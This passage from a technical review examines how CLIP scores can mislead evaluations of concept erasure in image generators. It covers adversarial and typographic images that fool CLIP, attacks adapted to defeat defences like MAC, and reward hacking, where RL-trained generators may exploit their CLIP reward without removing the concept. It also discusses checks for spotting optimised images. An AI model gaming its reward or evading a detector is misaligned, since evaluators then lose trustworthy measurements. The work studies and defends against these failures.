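| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

The Elo scores for caption match imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 62 percent of the time, and CLIP guidance to no guidance about 69 percent of the time. The higher CLIP score therefore partly reflected a real improvement in caption match. CLIP guidance hardly improved realism, for which people would prefer it to no guidance only 52 percent of the time.

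Nichol and colleagues steered the images with a CLIP model they had trained themselves on noisy images, and scored the results with a different one, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16. Half of the data in the main training run came from the dataset used to train OpenAI's CLIP, so the two models may have shared many errors. Using a separate scorer therefore did not remove the advantage of CLIP guidance.

The CLIP scores and the human ratings came from different images. The scores were for 64 by 64 pixel images made at a range of guidance strengths, while people rated larger images made at the strength that earlier raters had liked best. Raters may also have given unrealistic images lower ratings for matching the caption. The experiment still gives a good reason not to rank two methods by CLIP score when only one of them used CLIP to make its images.

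### One image that matches ten paintings

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for single images that each score high against many texts. They used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night*, and scored the results with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels.

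| Image | CLIP scores |
|---|---|
| Each painting, against its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise, against the ten titles | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| An unrecognisable optimised image, against the ten titles | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| An existing picture with optimised changes, against the ten titles | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| An image found without access to CLIP's weights, against the ten titles | 0.32 to 0.38 |

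The unrecognisable image shows none of the paintings, yet it beats every one of them on that painting's own title. CLIP's geometry leaves room for this. Suppose that ten text vectors all have a cosine of 0.51 with one another, the average that Liang and colleagues found for COCO captions. A vector pointing at their centre then has a cosine of

√( (1 + 9 × 0.51) / 10 ) ≈ 0.75

with each of the ten. Because of the modality gap, ordinary images stay far from that centre, but an optimised image can move towards it.

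An optimised image can also score highly on texts that were not used to optimise it. Freiberger and colleagues optimised an image for 25 ImageNet categories, and it outscored 99.9 percent of the real photographs in those categories. In the other 975 categories, it outscored 87 percent on average. They made similar images for BLIP and SigLIP, two newer image-text models, so replacing CLIP with one of these does not solve the problem.

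Optimised images can look ordinary. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with a picture of sunflowers and added terms to the optimisation that kept the picture clear. Its best images had an average CLIP score of about 0.66 with the same kind of art titles. The highest score was 0.709, for the title *Mona Lisa*, which is more than twice the painting's own score in Freiberger and colleagues' test.

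All these images make CLIP score a concept as present when it is absent. In an erasure test, they would make a successful method look like a failure, so its developers have no reason to produce them. They matter more in studies of attacks that try to bring an erased concept back. If the attack searches for inputs that maximise a CLIP score, a high score alone is weak evidence that the concept has returned.

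### Written words

A written word can mislead CLIP without any optimisation. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of 660 different everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For each photograph, the model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The researchers repeated the test with the handwriting covered up, and again with the same words added digitally. The table shows how often models chose the object.

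| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Handwritten words in images lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 59 points. GPT-4o, which answered a two-option question instead of comparing vectors, lost fewer than three points.

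Training data strongly affects how often handwriting misleads CLIP models. A ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered pool of web images chose the object in 88.7 percent of the photographs with handwriting, compared with 71.2 percent for the same design trained on pairs that a CLIP filter had picked from that pool. The filter probably favours images that contain the words of their own captions, which would pass the weakness on to the model trained on them.

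Words written in an image can make a CLIP test wrongly count a concept as erased or as still present. If an altered generator draws Grumpy Cat on a poster that reads "CAT", CLIP may score "cat" above "Grumpy Cat", and the test would count the concept as erased. An ordinary cat above the words "Grumpy Cat" could make the test count the concept as still present. Stable Diffusion 1.x rarely writes legible words, but newer generators such as Flux often do, so these errors are more likely in tests of newer models.

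Westerhoff and colleagues measured choices rather than individual scores. A choice can change because the written word's score rises while the object's stays the same, so their figures don't show how far a score for the target alone would fall. As a possible remedy, *Dyslexify* (2025) proposes finding the parts of CLIP that respond to written words and suppressing them when it scores an image, which requires no retraining. But for logos and brand names, the lettering may be part of the concept, so a scorer that ignored it could miss a logo that is still there.

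### Small changes that hide an object

A false claim of erasure requires a score that falls while the concept stays visible, the opposite of most of these examples. Adversarial attacks can cause this. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on photographs from ten datasets, including ones of pets, cars, food and aircraft. They changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 58.9 percent to 0.0, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.2 percent to 0.0.

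The object is as visible in these photographs as before the attack, but CLIP almost never assigns it the correct label. The attack can cause this by lowering the correct label's score, raising another's, or both. Kim and Um report accuracy, not cosine similarities, so their result applies most directly to erasure tests that use zero-shot classification.

Unlike an ordinary image generator, the attack also had full access to the CLIP model and computed a separate change for each photograph. A generator would have to learn weights that put a suitable pattern into every new image. Stable Diffusion's image decoder can produce an image that misleads CLIP, although it might be expected to smooth such patterns away. Freiberger and colleagues searched for images using this decoder, without access to CLIP's weights, and found one that scored at least as high as the real paintings. That image raised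 scores without showing the paintings, so it doesn't settle whether the decoder can also produce a clear picture of a cat that CLIP fails to recognise.

### Hardened versions of CLIP

Researchers have tried to make CLIP more resistant to altered images by continuing its training on them. Kim and Um compared several of the resulting models with their own defence, MAC, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets, using the versions trained against the stronger attack.

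| Version of CLIP ViT-B/32 | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1% | 0.2% |
| TeCoA | 47.8% | 13.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 50.8% | 15.1% |
| FARE | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| Original with MAC | 66.6% | 36.8% |

The retrained models lose between 9 and 19 percentage points on ordinary images and still fail on most altered ones. They would probably be worse than the original CLIP for a typical erasure test, where nobody has optimised the images against the scorer.

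MAC tries to undo attacks on the images it receives. It makes a second version of each image with small random changes, such as a slight rotation or blur. It then alters both versions to move their CLIP vectors away from where they started, making a larger change to a version that looks more corrupted. Finally, it averages the resulting scores. This takes 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for plain CLIP. On the original ten datasets, MAC raised accuracy on altered images from 0.0 to 45.2 percent and barely affected accuracy on ordinary ones.

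However, when Kim and Um designed the attack to account for MAC, accuracy fell to 17.5 percent. Freiberger and colleagues tried moving CLIP's image and text vectors closer together, and this defence was also weaker against an attack designed for it. The image that had outscored 99.9 percent of the photographs in its 25 categories outscored only 3.2 percent after the change, but a new image optimised against the modified CLIP outscored 63.2 percent.

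A hardened version of CLIP may catch images optimised against the original, but it offers much less protection if an erasure method trains against the hardened version.

### Erasure methods that train with a CLIP reward

Most erasure methods match noise predictions or edit weights directly, so they don't favour images that mislead a scorer. The risk is greater for methods based on reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces images, another model gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward images more likely. The reward can rise because the generator has stopped producing the concept or because its images exploit a weakness in the reward model. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking.

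When people train image generators for purposes other than removing a concept, rewards commonly rise while aspects of the images that the rewards don't measure get worse. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that rewards for human preference led to recurring styles and colours, and that rewards for drawing the requested objects led to missing or simplified backgrounds, sometimes very early in training.

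*FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to erasure in Flux. For objects and artists' styles, the erasure reward is

r = CLIP(image, prompt without the target)

For example, if the prompt is "a photo of a church near the beach", the comparison text leaves out the church. The reward therefore raises the score for the rest of the prompt without directly lowering the score for "church", so an image with a church on the beach might still get a fairly high reward. For nudity, the method adds a separate detector of explicit images to the CLIP reward.

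The size of the reward matters less than its rank within a group of images. Training compares several images from the same prompt and gives each one the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the images have nearly the same CLIP score, dividing by a small σ magnifies the differences between them. Differences of a few thousandths, which may have nothing to do with the concept, can then steer training as strongly as large ones.

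A second reward, also based on CLIP, protects unrelated concepts by favouring images that match their own prompts and resemble reference pictures in CLIP's vector space. In a test on gas pumps, ResNet-50's recognition rate stayed at 88.8 percent of its original level without this second part, but fell to zero with both parts. Rewarding a match with the rest of the prompt was evidently not enough to remove the object.

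The evidence of erasure comes from models other than the CLIP scorer. ResNet-50's recognition rate, averaged over ten objects, fell to 0.77 percent of its original level. A style classifier tested for Van Gogh's style, and NudeNet tested for nudity. If training had taught the generator to mislead only CLIP, these models should still have detected the target concepts.

The CLIP scores from tests on unrelated prompts are harder to interpret. After object erasure, the average score on COCO captions rose from 31.22 to 31.58, while FID, for which lower is better, rose from 43.55 to 46.09. The training prompts also included COCO captions, so the altered generator was trained to raise the score that the test measured. It may have learned to follow captions more closely while producing less realistic images, or to produce features that raise CLIP scores. The pattern is not consistent. FID improved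 after the erasure of nudity and of Van Gogh's style, and the CLIP score fell from 33.11 to 28.35 in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, put pressure on the target itself. They added a classifier for 20 kinds of object to CLIP ViT-B/32 and rewarded the generator when this classifier gave the target a low probability:

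r = 10 × (1 − p(target | image))

A second network, the critic, is also based on CLIP ViT-B/32. It predicts the final reward from partly denoised images, and training uses these predictions to identify which denoising steps helped. This makes learning more stable, but it also means that the reward and the feedback on each step both depend on the same CLIP model.

The reward can rise while the target is still in the image. As in any forced choice, CLIP could assign most of the probability to a large dog even though a smaller cat is still visible beside it. A pattern that hides the cat from CLIP would produce the same reward. Vysotskyi and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that a poor detector could lead to images that fool it without removing the concept. They do not report seeing this happen.

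Their tests give some evidence against it. The UnlearnCanvas classifier, which was not used in the training, failed to find the target in 95.4 percent of images. In sample images from successive stages of training, objects are replaced by other subjects or blend into the background. But the same classifier recognised only 81.6 percent of the other objects, so general damage may account for some of the missing targets. The GLIDE experiment also shows that an advantage gained with one model can carry over to another, at least when both are CLIP models. For nudity, Vysotskyi and colleagues took the reward from a separate detector and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet.

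TILDE's CLIP penalty also trains the generator to lower the target's score, but the penalty applies only above a threshold, so training does not reward scores below it.

One way to avoid the problem is to train without a model that grades the images. In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) generate images from the anchor prompt and train the generator to follow the same denoising steps when it receives the target prompt. Every sequence of steps gets the same reward, so there is no scorer to exploit. They chose this design partly because they expected reward models to be easy to hack, but their comparison doesn't demonstrate such hacking. On three sets of prompts for nudity, a version with a reward model had attack success rates of 2.1, 2.5 and 1.7 percent, compared with 2.8, 0.0 and 0.6 percent for the version without one. Another version with a reward model became unstable and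 lost image quality, which is a different failure from fooling the reward model.

Nobody appears to have shown that training with a CLIP loss or reward has taught an erased generator to draw its target in a way that people can see but CLIP misses. It may happen, since the attacks on photographs show that such images exist, and other work shows that generators often learn to exploit the reward they are trained on.

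### Choosing the version with the lowest score

Choosing between versions of a model by CLIP score can also favour CLIP's errors, even if none of them was trained on that score. Most erasure methods have settings, such as the number of training steps or the strength of the edit, and a researcher may try many and keep the version with the lowest CLIP score. Pham and colleagues, for instance, used their Erasure Score to help decide how much of a weight change to subtract.

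Part of the resulting bias comes from chance. Suppose 20 versions all have a true mean score of 0.220 for the target, and the researcher measures each with 100 images whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Each measured mean has a standard error of 0.005, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 0.211 on average. Scoring the chosen version on new images removes this part of the bias.

New images don't help when CLIP judges the output of one version of the generator less accurately than another's. In the following invented example, people and CLIP judge the same images from three versions.

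| Version | People see the target | CLIP detects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Weak edit | 30% | 28% |
| Medium edit | 10% | 9% |
| Strong edit with distorted objects | 18% | 5% |

The strong edit scores better with CLIP, although the medium edit leaves fewer visible targets. More images would only make the 5 percent figure more precise. Comparing a handful of versions is a far weaker search than adjusting every pixel, so it is unlikely to produce anything like Kim and Um's altered photographs. It can still select versions whose faint or distorted objects CLIP tends to miss. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the settings with one kind of model and reporting erasure with another, along with human labels.

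### Detecting optimised images

Several checks can reveal that someone has optimised an image against CLIP, but most of them look for scores that are too high. Chen and colleagues found that their altered images lost 63.2 percent of their CLIP score on average when converted to greyscale, while the originals lost only 8.5 percent. At those rates, an altered image that scored 0.66 would drop to about 0.24, and an ordinary one that scored 0.30 would drop to about 0.27. For an image x, their check measures the average change over N texts,

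D(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ | s(x, cᵢ) − s(grey(x), cᵢ) |

and flags the image if its original score is high and D is large, both in absolute terms and relative to that score.

The check reached 91 percent accuracy on an equal mix of altered and original images from 25 ImageNet categories. Chen and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs while examining these results, so accuracy on new images may be lower. They also doubted that the check would work for every kind of altered image, especially when altered and original images have similar scores. The check would miss a hidden target because it only flags images that score high.

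Freiberger and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise the visible traces of optimisation. It distinguished altered from ordinary ImageNet pictures with 99.0 percent accuracy, but they had made all the altered pictures in the same way, to raise CLIP scores. They also found that their optimised images were sensitive to cropping and to having parts covered, because the misleading information was spread across the whole picture. Comparing the full image's score with those of large crops could therefore expose some of them.

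For hidden targets, the measure that MAC uses to estimate corruption is more promising. It makes a small random change T to an image v and calculates how far the CLIP vector moves relative to its length:

d = ‖ f(T(v)) − f(v) ‖ / ‖ f(v) ‖

On ImageNet photographs, the average value of d rose steadily with the strength of the attack. A tester could calculate d for low-scoring images from an erased generator and compare it with d for the original generator's images. Unusually large values would suggest that small features are controlling the score, and people could look at those images first. Nobody has calibrated this measure for erased models, and distorted images might produce large values even without optimisation. The tester should also keep the check out of the training loss, since a generator trained to pass it could learn to evade it, as Kim and Um's adapted attack did with MAC.
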